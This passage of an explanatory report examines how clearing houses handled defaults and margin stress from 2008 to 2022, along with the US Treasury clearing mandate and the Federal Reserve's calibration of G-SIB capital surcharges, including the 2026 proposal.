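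The FSB also found that firms' decisions depend on how they manage counterparty risk and on whether their positions are one-sided, as Kubitza and colleagues reported in 2018. Pension funds and other clients can therefore be reluctant to clear even when there is an overall incentive to do so. Dealers with balanced portfolios have good reasons to clear voluntarily, so a mandate changes behaviour most among firms with one-sided portfolios, which in these models gain least from netting.

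## How clearing houses performed under stress

The first large test of clearing swaps came with Lehman's failure in September 2008, before governments had required anyone to clear them.

### Lehman's cleared swaps

According to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008), the London clearing house guaranteed 66,390 of Lehman's interest-rate swaps, with a total notional value of $9 trillion. Notional value is the sum on which the two sides calculate their payments, and it far exceeds what either could lose.

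On the day of the default, traders on loan from member banks helped the clearing house's staff hedge the largest risks. They reviewed the portfolio daily and added hedges as markets moved. Between 24 September and 3 October, LCH.Clearnet auctioned the swaps and their hedges to its members in five portfolios, one for each currency. Lehman's own margin covered the cost, so LCH.Clearnet did not use the default fund and the surviving members did not have to share a loss.

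This is the clearing house's own account, but Breeden (2025) also says in *A system-wide approach to system-wide resilience*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that Lehman's cleared positions caused no loss. Clearing may not fully explain the sharp contrast with credit default swaps, which few firms cleared at the time, because interest-rate swaps are easier to value and hedge. LCH.Clearnet handled about half of the interbank market in interest-rate swaps, and its members had agreed in advance to supply traders and take part in the auctions.

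### One power trader at Nasdaq

Ten years later, a much smaller default did more damage. Einar Aas, a private Norwegian trader and a member of Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, held a large position that lost money when the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The clearing house had set margin to cover a change of about €4, which was two and a half times that earlier maximum but not enough to cover the loss.

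Nasdaq Clearing demanded more margin that day. Aas could not pay in full, and the clearing house declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning. Selling his position on the open market might have moved prices further, so the clearing house invited four of the market's 166 members to bid in a closed auction.

The loss exceeded everything Aas had posted by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million from its own capital, and the default fund paid €107 million, about 68% of what the other members had contributed. They had until 17 September to replace the money. Members that missed the deadline would themselves face default, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq says more than 90 percent of commodity clearing buffer restored* (2018). The Norwegian power company Statkraft had to pay €5 million, according to its announcement *EUR 5m to default fund* (2018).

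All the members paid on time and the market stayed open, so Nasdaq Clearing contained the default. But most of the cost fell on firms that had no part in Aas's bets. Nasdaq Clearing also raised margins on positions like his, so some members may have had to make both payments in the same week.

Aas's portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the margin in Nasdaq's commodity clearing service. It was dangerous because it was large relative to the few members able to take it over, which a share of total margin does not measure. As with Archegos, regulatory limits did not detect the problem. Norway's regulator confirmed that Aas was within position limits when he defaulted.

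Nasdaq called the price move a "Black Swan", but *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*, from the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen, describes serious deficiencies at the clearing house, including insufficient margin calls. The regulator fined it 300 million kronor, which a court later cut to 250 million. But Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established whether an error in the margin calculation caused the 2018 losses. Nasdaq Clearing did not disclose the auction result, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the price move and how much from the discount the bidders demanded.

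The members eventually got most of their money back. By September 2021, Nasdaq's *Clearing Operations* estimated that the recovery from Aas and payments from Nasdaq's relief programme would together cover about 80% of the initial loss.

### The demand for cash in March 2020

The fall in markets at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic tested whether firms could meet clearing houses' demands for cash. It left the procedures for handling a default largely untested, because no major clearing member defaulted.

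The Basel Committee and the international bodies for payment systems and securities regulation surveyed clearing houses and their users afterwards. Their *Review of margining practices* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2022) estimates that daily calls for variation margin rose from around $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion. Initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion over the month. Members left another $115 billion at clearing houses beyond what the rules required, so total collateral there grew by $415 billion, or roughly 40%.

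Initial margin ties up cash for longer than variation margin, because the clearing house keeps it while the position is open. Most of the $300 billion rise in initial margin came from higher volatility and the way clearing houses' models reacted to it, and only a small part came from increased trading. Over the same weeks, initial margin on uncleared derivatives stayed fairly stable for a given portfolio, because the standard model for them is deliberately conservative and less sensitive to recent volatility. The rise at clearing houses was therefore partly due to the design of their models.

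More than half of the clients in the survey reported no significant increase in their need for cash, but some needed far more than they had expected. Clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks were supporting the markets in which they borrowed. The balance sheets of the main central banks grew by $8 trillion over 2020, according to a 2022 Bank of England speech. Much of that money had other purposes, so the total does not measure the cost of keeping margin calls manageable. Because of the support, nobody knows how clearing would have fared in March 2020 on its own.

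### How margin calls can feed on themselves

Breeden said the strain in 2020 came partly from a spiral in which margin calls forced sales, and the sales raised volatility and margin again. Economists call margin procyclical when it rises in bad times and falls in good times.

Suppose members hold positions worth $100 billion, and the clearing house sets initial margin at three times the standard deviation of daily price changes. The standard deviation is 1%, so the members have posted $3 billion. They have another $1.5 billion in spare cash. Bad news then raises the standard deviation to 1.6%, and every $1 billion of positions the members sell raises it by another 0.01 percentage points.

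| Round | Standard deviation (%) | Margin (% of positions) | Positions the members can afford ($bn) | Total sold so far ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 4.80 | 93.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 4.99 | 90.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 5.09 | 88.4 | 11.6 |
| Final position | 1.74 | 5.21 | 86.4 | 13.6 |

The members end up selling more than twice as much as the original shock required. If each sale had double the effect on volatility, they would sell $34.5 billion before the spiral stopped. With $0.3 billion more in spare cash at the start, they would sell nothing. The example leaves out the members' losses as prices fell, which would drain their cash and make the spiral worse.

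The clearing house could prevent the sudden demand by charging 4.8% all the time, but its members would then have to tie up an extra $1.8 billion in calm markets. Breeden calls this a trilemma between how well margin covers the risk, how much it costs over time and how sharply it reacts to stress. A clearing house can improve one only by making another worse. She also notes the pressure to lower margins in good times, which makes the later increases larger.

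### Energy and nickel in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused extreme price moves in energy and other commodities. On 1 March, variation margin calls at British clearing houses reached £34 billion, six times their normal level and more than the £29 billion of 18 March 2020. Initial margin rose by 13% at its peak, compared with around 30% in 2020. According to the Bank of England, the rise was smaller partly because the shocks affected fewer markets and partly because commodity margins were already high after earlier volatility. The second reason supports the argument for keeping margins higher in calm markets.

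Energy companies had a particular problem with variation margin. Suppose a gas producer has sold a million megawatt-hours of next winter's output through futures at €80 each, and the price rises to €200. It immediately owes €120 million in variation margin. Its gas is worth €120 million more, but customers won't pay for it until winter. Traders and hedgers whose positions had moved against them bore the losses in these markets, and the wider strain came from having to pay so quickly. Breeden said the spiral she described was visible in commodity markets in early 2022.

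The clearing houses' reserves might also have proved too small if a large member had failed. The turmoil exceeded some of the biggest shocks they had used to size their default funds, according to The Asian Banker's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO analyse margining dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets*. Some clearing houses then revised their stress tests.

In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose by $21,000 a tonne in two days and then by another $53,000 overnight. The previous record for a two-day rise was $4,800. As well as relying on margin, the exchange suspended trading in nickel and cancelled the overnight trades.

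Cancelling a trade spares one side a loss by taking away the other side's gain, so traders with winning positions bore part of the cost of restoring order. The cancellations also make it impossible to know whether the margin and default fund at the LME's clearing house would have been enough. Much of the price rise was related to one client's very large position, built up through an opaque set of contracts. Most of these were bilateral rather than cleared, so the clearing house could not easily judge what would happen if the client ran short of cash.

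### The same banks in many clearing houses

Large banks belong to many clearing houses, which connects the clearing houses to one another. Kroszner (2025), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, noted in his speech *Financial stability in light of new global challenges* that the 11 largest groups of clearing members all belong to 16 of the world's 26 largest clearing houses. At most clearing houses, the top five members supply between 30% and 60% of the default fund.

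Suppose banks P and Q both belong to clearing houses X and Y. P fails, the margin it posted at each clearing house is too small to cover its losses there, and each clearing house asks Q for 6. Q has 10 in cash, so it can meet either demand but not both. It defaults on one of them, and that clearing house now has two failed members. Q's payment to one clearing house has left the other short, even though X and Y have no contract with each other.

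The exposure limits do not address this problem because they exempt clearing exposures. They also measure what a bank could lose if a counterparty failed, whereas Q gets into trouble here because two clearing houses demand cash on the same day.

Kroszner reported that ten members accounted for more than half of the net increase in initial margin at the largest British clearing houses in early 2020, and that the top ten members faced nearly 80% of the initial margin calls after Russia invaded Ukraine. These members also hold a large share of positions in normal times, but Kroszner did not say how large, so the two figures alone do not prove that stress makes margin demands more concentrated. He cited separate research for that claim.

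He also thought that large members could generally cope with trouble at a single clearing house. Their ability to absorb losses helps protect everyone else. He worried about a shock severe enough that many clearing houses would need money from the same banks at once. The Bank of England is responsible for some of the largest clearing houses, but it can see these obligations only for British entities, so it can't see the whole network.

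### Safer counterparties, sudden demands for cash

Breeden argues that clearing simplifies the links between firms through netting, sets a common standard of risk management and makes the handling of a default more predictable. Kroszner argues that the growth of clearing has made the system more resilient by reducing counterparty risk.

The record since 2008 partly supports central clearing. By March 2020, firms cleared about 80% of interest-rate derivatives and 60% of credit default swaps, up from about 40% and 10% in 2008. Together with other reforms, this put at least $1 trillion of additional collateral behind over-the-counter derivatives. Prices moved violently that month, but without causing the widespread fear of counterparties that had frozen markets after Lehman failed. Banks also had more capital by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to clearing alone.

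The speeches also include much of the argument that clearing moved the risk. Pirrong had predicted a shift from credit risk to liquidity risk, and in 2020 firms could find the cash they needed partly because central banks were lending freely. Yet the alternative to prompt margin calls is to let unpaid losses build up, as they did before 2008. Abandoning clearing houses would not end the spiral either. Breeden pointed out that the same spiral appeared in bilateral markets during the British government bond crisis of autumn 2022.

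On balance, the evidence supports clearing for large, standardized markets, as long as members can get cash in a crisis. There is less evidence about what would happen if a very large bank failed. Lehman is the closest case, and it failed before the mandates had concentrated so much business in clearing houses. The later episodes involved a single power trader or no major default.

### Changes to margin practice

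In January 2025, the international bodies behind the 2022 review published three reports on margin (IOSCO, *Global standard-setting bodies publish three Final Reports on margin*, 2025). According to Breeden, clearing houses should disclose more about how their models work and consult their members before changing them, so that firms can better predict how much margin they might owe. Firms should also test whether they could meet large margin calls and make sure they have reliable sources of cash. In a Bank of England exercise that simulated a market shock, clearing members materially overestimated their initial margin compared with the clearing houses' forecasts, but Breeden thought they might underestimate it after a long calm period.

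JD Supra's *International bodies report on effective practices for streamlining variation margin* lists another set of recommendations, covering scheduled and unscheduled margin calls during the day, the use of surplus collateral to meet them, and how clearing houses pass the money on. These details affect how much cash the market needs. If a clearing house collects $10 billion in the morning and pays it out in the evening, the firms owed the money cannot spend or lend it in the meantime.

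Many commodity clearing houses now have measures to limit how quickly initial margin can rise. Slower increases give members time to find cash, but leave the clearing house less protected if a member defaults in the meantime. Breeden did not propose a single formula. An increase that is too sudden for a market of small companies may be acceptable in one where large banks trade, and regulators still leave clearing houses considerable discretion.

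### If a clearing house fails

In *Are Clearing Houses the New Central Banks?* (2014), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recalled the failure of Hong Kong's futures clearing house during the 1987 stock market crash. Futures and commodities clearing stopped and the stock market closed, which hurt people who had never traded futures. Tucker argued that requiring firms to use clearing houses had increased the danger, because members and managers who expect a government rescue have less reason to control extreme risks.

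He saw two possible responses. One was to make clearing houses part of the state, like central banks. The other was to require credible plans for recovery and resolution. In recovery, the clearing house allocates its losses under its own rules and keeps operating, while in resolution the authorities take charge of its failure. Both kinds of plan have to make clear who pays once margin and the default fund run out.

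At that point, a clearing house can ask members for more cash or pay less than the full variation margin to members whose positions have gained. If losing members owe 100 but pay only 80, each winner might receive 80% of its gain. As a last resort, the clearing house can cancel contracts, which is known as tear-up. Kroszner said in 2025 that nothing this extreme had yet happened.

All these measures help the clearing house by passing its losses to members. A bank that relies on its gains at one clearing house to meet a margin call at another may then be unable to pay. If the clearing house cancels the bank's contracts, the bank also loses the protection they provided and has to replace them in a market already under stress.

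Nasdaq's reforms after the Aas default created the same tension on a small scale, because they protected the clearing house better but exposed its members to larger demands in a crisis. By September 2021, the clearing house could demand further payments of up to 230% of a member's contributions to the default funds, so a member that had paid in €10 million could owe another €23 million. Nasdaq also separated its default funds completely, so that a loss in electricity trading could no longer use up money from members who traded only shares. Members share less risk under this arrangement, but it stops losses from spreading between funds, much like the separate units in Simon's watchmaking parable.

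Plans have begun to cover more than one clearing house at a time. Kroszner described joint exercises in which major clearing houses practise selling off large positions without worsening market stress. The Bank of England was preparing a rule, due to take effect in 2026, that would require clearing houses to assess and manage the risks their operations pose to the wider financial system.

### Clearing US Treasury securities

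The next large expansion of mandatory clearing covers US government bonds (Treasuries) rather than derivatives. In December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring clearing houses for Treasuries to make their direct members clear eligible trades. As of early December 2026, the mandate has not taken effect. The SEC's *Treasury Clearing Implementation* page lists deadlines of 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repo, each a year later than the original date.

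For purchases and sales, the rule covers members' trades with securities dealers and brokers, and trades on platforms where a member acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. It exempts trades with central banks, governments and individuals. Before the rule, one side of a trade on such a platform might go through the clearing house while the other did not. National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN?* explains that the clearing house therefore could not see or manage part of the risk. The rule for repo is much broader.

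A further delay looks unlikely. Mark Uyeda, the commissioner leading the work, said in September 2026 that the SEC did not currently intend to move the dates again (Mondaq's *The Desk*, 2026). In an industry survey that month, more than half of respondents had funded projects to prepare for repo clearing, up from 38% a year earlier. On 30 October, the SEC (2026) exempted some repo trades between affiliated companies and some with foreign counterparties.

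Who should pay for a default is still an open question. In September the SEC postponed a decision on a fund that one Treasury clearing house wants to set up against the failure of a member. *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* (Corso, 2026) reports that smaller brokers complained they would have to pay for the largest members.

Regulators are also allowing more links between clearing houses. Many traders hold Treasuries at one clearing house and offsetting futures at another, and without a link they must post full margin at both. In April, the SEC (2026) extended an existing link between the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, which clears Treasuries, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) to cover some customers as well as members. *CME, via libera SEC al cross-margining sui Treasury* (TradingCenter.it, 2026) reports that on 27 November the SEC approved a similar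 link between CME and its new Treasury clearing house, with a launch planned for 7 December.

In the article's hypothetical example, a broker owes margin of $10 million on its bonds and $8 million on its futures, but only $12 million in total if the clearing houses assess the two positions together. The $6 million saving depends on bond and futures prices continuing to move together and on the clearing houses acting jointly if the broker defaults. Breeden warned that if such a link broke down, the extra margin could be large and unexpected. The broker would then have to find the $6 million at short notice, possibly while other brokers needed cash for the same reason.

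## Extra capital for systemically important banks

The capital surcharge for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) makes the banks at the centre of the network less likely to fail, without changing the links between banks as exposure limits and central clearing do. Haldane and May wanted capital requirements to reflect the damage a bank's failure would do to the system, and the surcharge is the closest regulators have come to that.

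The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge needs $20 billion more common equity, the strongest part of Tier 1 capital, than the general rules require. A bank that falls short can keep operating but faces restrictions on dividends and bonuses.

### How a bank gets its score

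The Basel Committee scores each bank against the world's largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the surcharge, describes the American version of this method, called method 1. Method 1 uses twelve indicators in five categories, and each category has a 20% weight, divided equally among its indicators.

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
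| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments; underwriting of shares and bonds |
| Complexity | Notional value of over-the-counter derivatives; securities held for trading or available for sale; assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities |

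For each indicator, the bank divides its own amount by the total for a worldwide sample that includes the 75 largest banks. It multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000, then adds up the scores for all twelve indicators. A bank with 3% of the total for every indicator would score 300. Substitutability can contribute at most 100 points, so a bank's score in that category stops rising once its average share reaches 5%.

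A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB. Its surcharge is 1% for a score of 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points, reaching 2.5% at 430. The surcharge is 3.5% at 530 and rises by one percentage point for every further 100 points.

### Totals instead of links

In models of concentrated networks, the most connected banks do the most damage when they fail. Yet only two of the twelve indicators directly measure a bank's dealings with other financial institutions, and together they make up about 13% of the score. The third indicator of interconnectedness, securities issued, includes the market value of the bank's own shares, so a rise in its share price can increase its interconnectedness score.

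Even the two direct indicators are totals that don't show who has lent to whom. Suppose banks X and Y each owe 20 to each of five other banks. X's lenders have capital of 10 each, and Y's have 50 each. If lenders recover nothing, X's failure brings down all five of its lenders and Y's failure brings down none, but both banks get the same points for interconnectedness.

Totals are still useful. A liquidity requirement based on them made crises rarer in the simulations by Gai and colleagues. A score based on totals can be used to identify the big hubs, but it cannot be used to distinguish a dangerous hub from a harmless one of the same size. Banks already collect some of the missing information, although the score uses only the sum of their exposures. The Federal Reserve points out that American G-SIBs track their exposures to individual counterparties every day to comply with the exposure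 limits, and that many of the same exposures go into the interconnectedness indicator.

The totals also depend on which firms count as financial institutions. The 2026 proposal would add private equity funds, asset managers and exchange-traded funds. This would raise the measured interconnectedness of any bank that deals with them, even if the bank's business stayed the same.

### Equalizing expected harm

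A score ranks banks but does not show how much capital each should hold. The Federal Reserve's 2015 white paper, *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, states that "there is no widely accepted calibration methodology" for such a surcharge. Federal Reserve staff chose a method they called the expected impact framework.

The expected harm from a bank is the probability that it fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do to the financial system. If a G-SIB holds the same capital as other banks and is equally likely to fail, its expected harm is greater, because a G-SIB's failure by definition does more harm. The surcharge should lower the G-SIB's probability of failure enough that its expected harm equals that of a "reference bank", a large bank that is not a G-SIB. If the G-SIB's failure would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, it has to be half as likely to fail.

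The calculation therefore needs a relation between capital and the probability of failure. Federal Reserve staff took the annual returns of the 50 largest American banking groups from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and looked at the worst 5% of them. The line they fitted, as given in the Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, is

y = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

where y is the return and x is the percentage of cases in which returns were that bad or worse. For x = 1, y is −4.36, so a large bank has about a 1% chance of losing at least 4.36% of its risk-weighted assets in a given year. For x = 0.5, the loss is about 5.9%.

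Suppose a bank has a capital ratio of k and fails when losses bring that ratio down to f. Its probability of failure in a year, in percent, is then

p(k) = e^[(f + 4.36 − k) / 2.18]

Every additional 1.51 percentage points of capital halves this probability, because 2.18 × ln(2) = 1.51. In general, if the G-SIB's failure would do H times as much harm as the reference bank's,

surcharge = 2.18 × ln(H)

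A bank whose failure would be twice as harmful therefore needs a surcharge of about 1.5 percentage points. Here is the calculation for banks that hold 10% capital and fail at 4.5%:

| | Reference bank | G-SIB without surcharge | G-SIB with surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | 10 | 10 | 11.51 |
| Loss that makes it fail (%) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.01 |
| Chance of failure in a year (%) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
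| Harm if it fails | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected harm per year | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.59 |

The surcharge would be the same if the banks started with 8% capital or failed at 3%. Both k and f drop out of the formula, so the Federal Reserve did not have to decide at what point a bank fails. But they drop out only because the fitted relation is a straight line in the logarithm of x. If very large losses are more common than that line implies, extra capital reduces the chance of failure by less, and the surcharge should be higher.

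The data are also thinnest for very large losses. Fifty banks over 111 quarters make about 5,500 observations, so the worst 0.1% consists of five or six. Each observation covers four quarters, so one terrible quarter at a bank can appear in several observations. The Federal Reserve gave a 99% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 2.4 for the slope of 2.18, and noted that the true uncertainty was greater because the future may not resemble the sample. Within that interval, the surcharge for a bank twice as harmful as the reference bank ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

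The formula also assumes that banks fail only because of losses, so its estimate of how likely a bank is to fail leaves out runs on solvent banks. Short-term borrowing affects only the estimate of the harm a failure would do, and only in the second of the two American scores.

### Methods 1 and 2

An American G-SIB must calculate two scores and hold the higher of the resulting surcharges. Method 2 keeps four of the five Basel categories but replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, such as repo and large deposits from other firms. These lenders can withdraw their money quickly and force the bank into fire sales.

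Method 2 also uses fixed coefficients in place of current worldwide totals. Under method 1, a bank's score depends on its share of a worldwide total that changes every year, so the score can rise because other banks have shrunk. Method 2 multiplies the bank's own dollar amounts by coefficients that the Federal Reserve derived from the worldwide totals for 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), the final version of the surcharge rule, justifies the fixed coefficients as a way to make scores more predictable. A bank could then plan its capital without guessing what 75 competitors would do.

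The same formula sets the surcharge under both methods, but each needs its own reference bank. The Federal Reserve considered four candidates. These are the surcharges they would have implied for JPMorgan Chase, the highest-scoring American bank, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty about the slope:

| Reference bank | Reference score, method 1 | Surcharge, method 1 (%) | Reference score, method 2 | Surcharge, method 2 (%) |
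|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4 | 37 | 6.0–7.7 |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4 | 60 | 5.1–6.5 |
| The highest-scoring American bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5 | 85 | 4.4–5.7 |
| A hypothetical bank on the borderline | 130 | 2.5–3.2 | 100 | 4.1–5.3 |

The Federal Reserve called all four conceptually plausible. Under method 1, the choice among them changes the surcharge by a factor of almost four, far more than the statistical uncertainty does.

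The Federal Reserve chose the borderline bank as its reference, arguing that any lower reference score would hold G-SIBs to a stricter standard than some banks just below the line. It also had to decide where to draw the line. Under method 1, no American bank scored between 51 and 146, so any line in that gap would have produced the same list of eight G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve chose 130, near the top of the gap, to match the international standard. Under method 2, the gap ran from 85 to 213, and it chose 100, near the bottom, citing the particular danger of short-term funding and its legal duty to protect American financial stability. Both reasons support a stricter surcharge, but they don't lead to any particular number. A reference score of 200 would have left the list of G-SIBs unchanged and lowered every surcharge the formula gives under method 2 by 1.5 percentage points.

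### From the formula to the rule

The formula implies that surcharges should rise with the logarithm of the score, so that each doubling of the score adds the same amount. The final rule instead adds half a percentage point for every 100 points of score. Fixed steps are simpler, and they stop the largest banks from growing much without holding more capital. The Federal Reserve also preferred to be stricter at the top of the scale, where it had the least data.

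The next table shows the rule applied to the scores the Federal Reserve estimated in 2015. The last column shows the formula's range for method 2 with the borderline reference bank.

| Bank | Method 1 score | Method 1 surcharge (%) | Method 2 score | Method 2 surcharge (%) | Formula's range, method 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 473 | 2.5 | 857 | 4.5 | 4.1–5.3 |
| Citigroup | 409 | 2.0 | 714 | 3.5 | 3.7–4.8 |
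| Goldman Sachs | 248 | 1.5 | 585 | 3.0 | 3.4–4.3 |
| Bank of America | 311 | 1.5 | 559 | 3.0 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 224 | 1.0 | 545 | 3.0 | 3.2–4.2 |
| Wells Fargo | 197 | 1.0 | 352 | 2.0 | 2.4–3.1 |
| State Street | 146 | 1.0 | 275 | 1.5 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 149 | 1.0 | 213 | 1.0 | 1.4–1.9 |

Method 2 gives a higher surcharge for seven of the eight banks and the same surcharge for Bank of New York Mellon, so in practice it mostly determines the American surcharge. Only JPMorgan Chase's method 2 surcharge falls within the range the formula suggested, and the other seven are below it. The method 2 steps are therefore more lenient than the Federal Reserve indicated when it described its steps as falling in the lower end of the range.

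In this procedure, the slope of 2.18 is a statistical estimate and the indicators are measurements, but the harm from a bank's failure is neither estimated nor measured. The Clearing House, a trade association for large banks, objected in *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology Used to Calibrate the U.S* (2016) that the method simply assumes harm is proportional to certain characteristics of the bank. It also found the slope very sensitive to the sample.

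The trade association's first objection is correct. The Federal Reserve assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm, but also gave reasons to think the harm would be more than double. For example, a bank that dumps a large portfolio pushes prices down further than one that sells a small portfolio. If harm rose with the square of the score, the formula would double every surcharge, because ln(H²) = 2 × ln(H). Correcting the assumption would therefore probably cost the association's members money.

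The Federal Reserve also had to judge how well historical losses predicted future ones. Government rescues had kept some losses out of the data, and failed banks dropped out of the sample before their final losses were counted, so the data made failure look less likely than it was. But reforms after the crisis had made large losses less likely in future. The Federal Reserve could not measure these effects, and assumed that the rescues and the reforms roughly cancelled out.

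The Federal Reserve had considered two other ways to set the surcharge. One was to weigh all the social costs and benefits of more capital. A Basel Committee study had found that the best general requirement was 13% of risk-weighted assets, which could imply a surcharge of up to 6%. The other was to offset the savings G-SIBs get when lenders charge them less because they expect a government rescue. Both methods need numbers that nobody could estimate precisely enough for individual banks, and the Federal Reserve concluded that every available method was highly sensitive to its assumptions.

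The case for a surcharge rests on Haldane and May's earlier argument and does not depend on the formula. The Federal Reserve added that a surcharge gives banks a reason to become less systemically important.

### The proposal of March 2026

Fixed coefficients have an obvious drawback. They turn dollars into points at the same rate every year, although the dollar loses value and the economy grows. Take a bank with a method 2 score of 600, of which 420 points come from the four Basel categories and 180 from short-term funding. If every bank in the world grows by 20%, its method 1 score stays the same. Its method 2 score rises to 684, because the 420 points become 504, and its surcharge goes up from 3% to 3.5%. (The funding part does not change, because under the current rule it is a ratio.)

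The Federal Reserve foresaw this in 2015 and promised to review the coefficients periodically. It reports that the combined method 2 scores of the eight G-SIBs rose by 18% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. It now proposes to divide the coefficients for the four Basel categories by 1.2, which roughly matches the 20-percentage-point gap between the two trends.

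From then on it would adjust the coefficients every year for growth in nominal GDP, which includes both inflation and real growth, using a three-year average. If nominal GDP and the bank in the example both grow by 4% a year, the bank's score would stay at 420 points with indexing. With fixed coefficients, it would rise to 622 after ten years, adding about a percentage point to the bank's surcharge even though the bank is no larger relative to the economy.

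The coefficients would not rise if average GDP fell. If they did, banks would face higher surcharges in a long recession, which is the same kind of feedback that makes margin calls dangerous.

The proposal would also change how the score treats short-term funding. The score currently divides a bank's weighted short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. If two banks each have $200 billion of this funding, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 140 points and a bank with $1 trillion gets 70, although both might have to sell assets on the same scale if their lenders left. A bank can also lower its score by taking on more risky assets. The Federal Reserve would count the amount of funding instead of the ratio, and would reduce this category's weight from about 30% of total scores to the 20% it had intended. It attributes the excess partly to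 the limited data available in 2015.

Surcharges would also rise in smaller steps, by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score. At present, when a bank's score rises from 629 to 630, its surcharge jumps from 3% to 3.5%, which means another $5 billion of capital for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Under the proposal, the surcharge would go from 3.2% to 3.3%. The change is not meant to raise or lower surcharges overall, but it would raise them slightly for banks near the top of a current step, where scores tend to cluster. Several indicators would also become averages over the year instead of snapshots on 31 December, so that banks could no longer lower their scores by shrinking for a few days.

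Federal Reserve staff told the Board that they expect the surcharge changes to reduce the G-SIBs' common equity requirements by 3.8% (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). For a bank whose total requirement is 11% of its risk-weighted assets, that is a cut of about 0.4 percentage points. Most of the reduction comes from the lower coefficients and the new treatment of short-term funding.

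No final rule exists as of early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalize the surcharge and the wider capital rules shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). She expected a vote on the wider rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Bank executives expected the Federal Reserve to finalize the surcharge alongside the wider rules, without major changes to the text (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026).

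### Growth or systemic risk

The banks' main argument is that, under the fixed coefficients, their surcharges rose because the economy grew, not because they became more systemically important. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues make this argument in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note from the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks. They think the proposal corrects only part of the problem.

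The Federal Reserve's own formula supports adjusting for inflation and growth, and few people could object to doing so. The surcharge depends only on the ratio of a bank's score to the reference score, which is the score of a bank on the borderline. If inflation and growth raise all scores by 20%, that ratio does not change, and neither should the surcharge. But the rule fixes the reference score at a set number of points, so every bank's score rises relative to it.

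The size of the correction is harder to defend. The Federal Reserve wrote that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept", but a bank can be large relative to other banks or relative to the economy. The factor of 1.2 comes from comparing method 2 with method 1, which measures a bank against its peers. If all the world's largest banks doubled in size while the economy did not grow, their method 1 scores would stay the same, although governments would find them much harder to rescue. The Federal Reserve chose GDP as the benchmark for future years but did not apply it to the years since 2019. Its proposal also shows that G-SIBs' assets have grown faster since 2020 than their earlier trend.

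It asked for comments on an alternative that would adjust the coefficients for consumer prices only. The score of a bank that grew in line with the economy would then rise slowly. It should rise if the harm from a large bank's failure grows with the economy, but not if the bank becomes less dangerous as the economy around it grows. The data in the 2015 paper don't show which is true, because the paper assumed the harm instead of measuring it.

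Banks have also used the formula to argue for lower surcharges. Since the crisis, G-SIBs have had to issue long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. The Financial Services Forum (2025) argued that this debt makes a G-SIB less likely to fail and its failure less harmful. The Forum therefore multiplied the probability of failure by 0.7 and the harm by 0.9, which together reduce expected harm by 37%. With the Federal Reserve's slope, that would lower every surcharge by about one percentage point, since 2.18 × ln(0.63) is −1.0.

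Passmore and von Hafften (2019), both economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a similar approach but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, they estimated that the Basel surcharges should be 3 to 8.25 percentage points higher. They argued that the Basel framework underestimates how likely banks are to fail, ignores short-term funding and leaves out too many banks. Method 2 already accounts for short-term funding at American banks, so these estimates cannot simply be added to the American surcharge.

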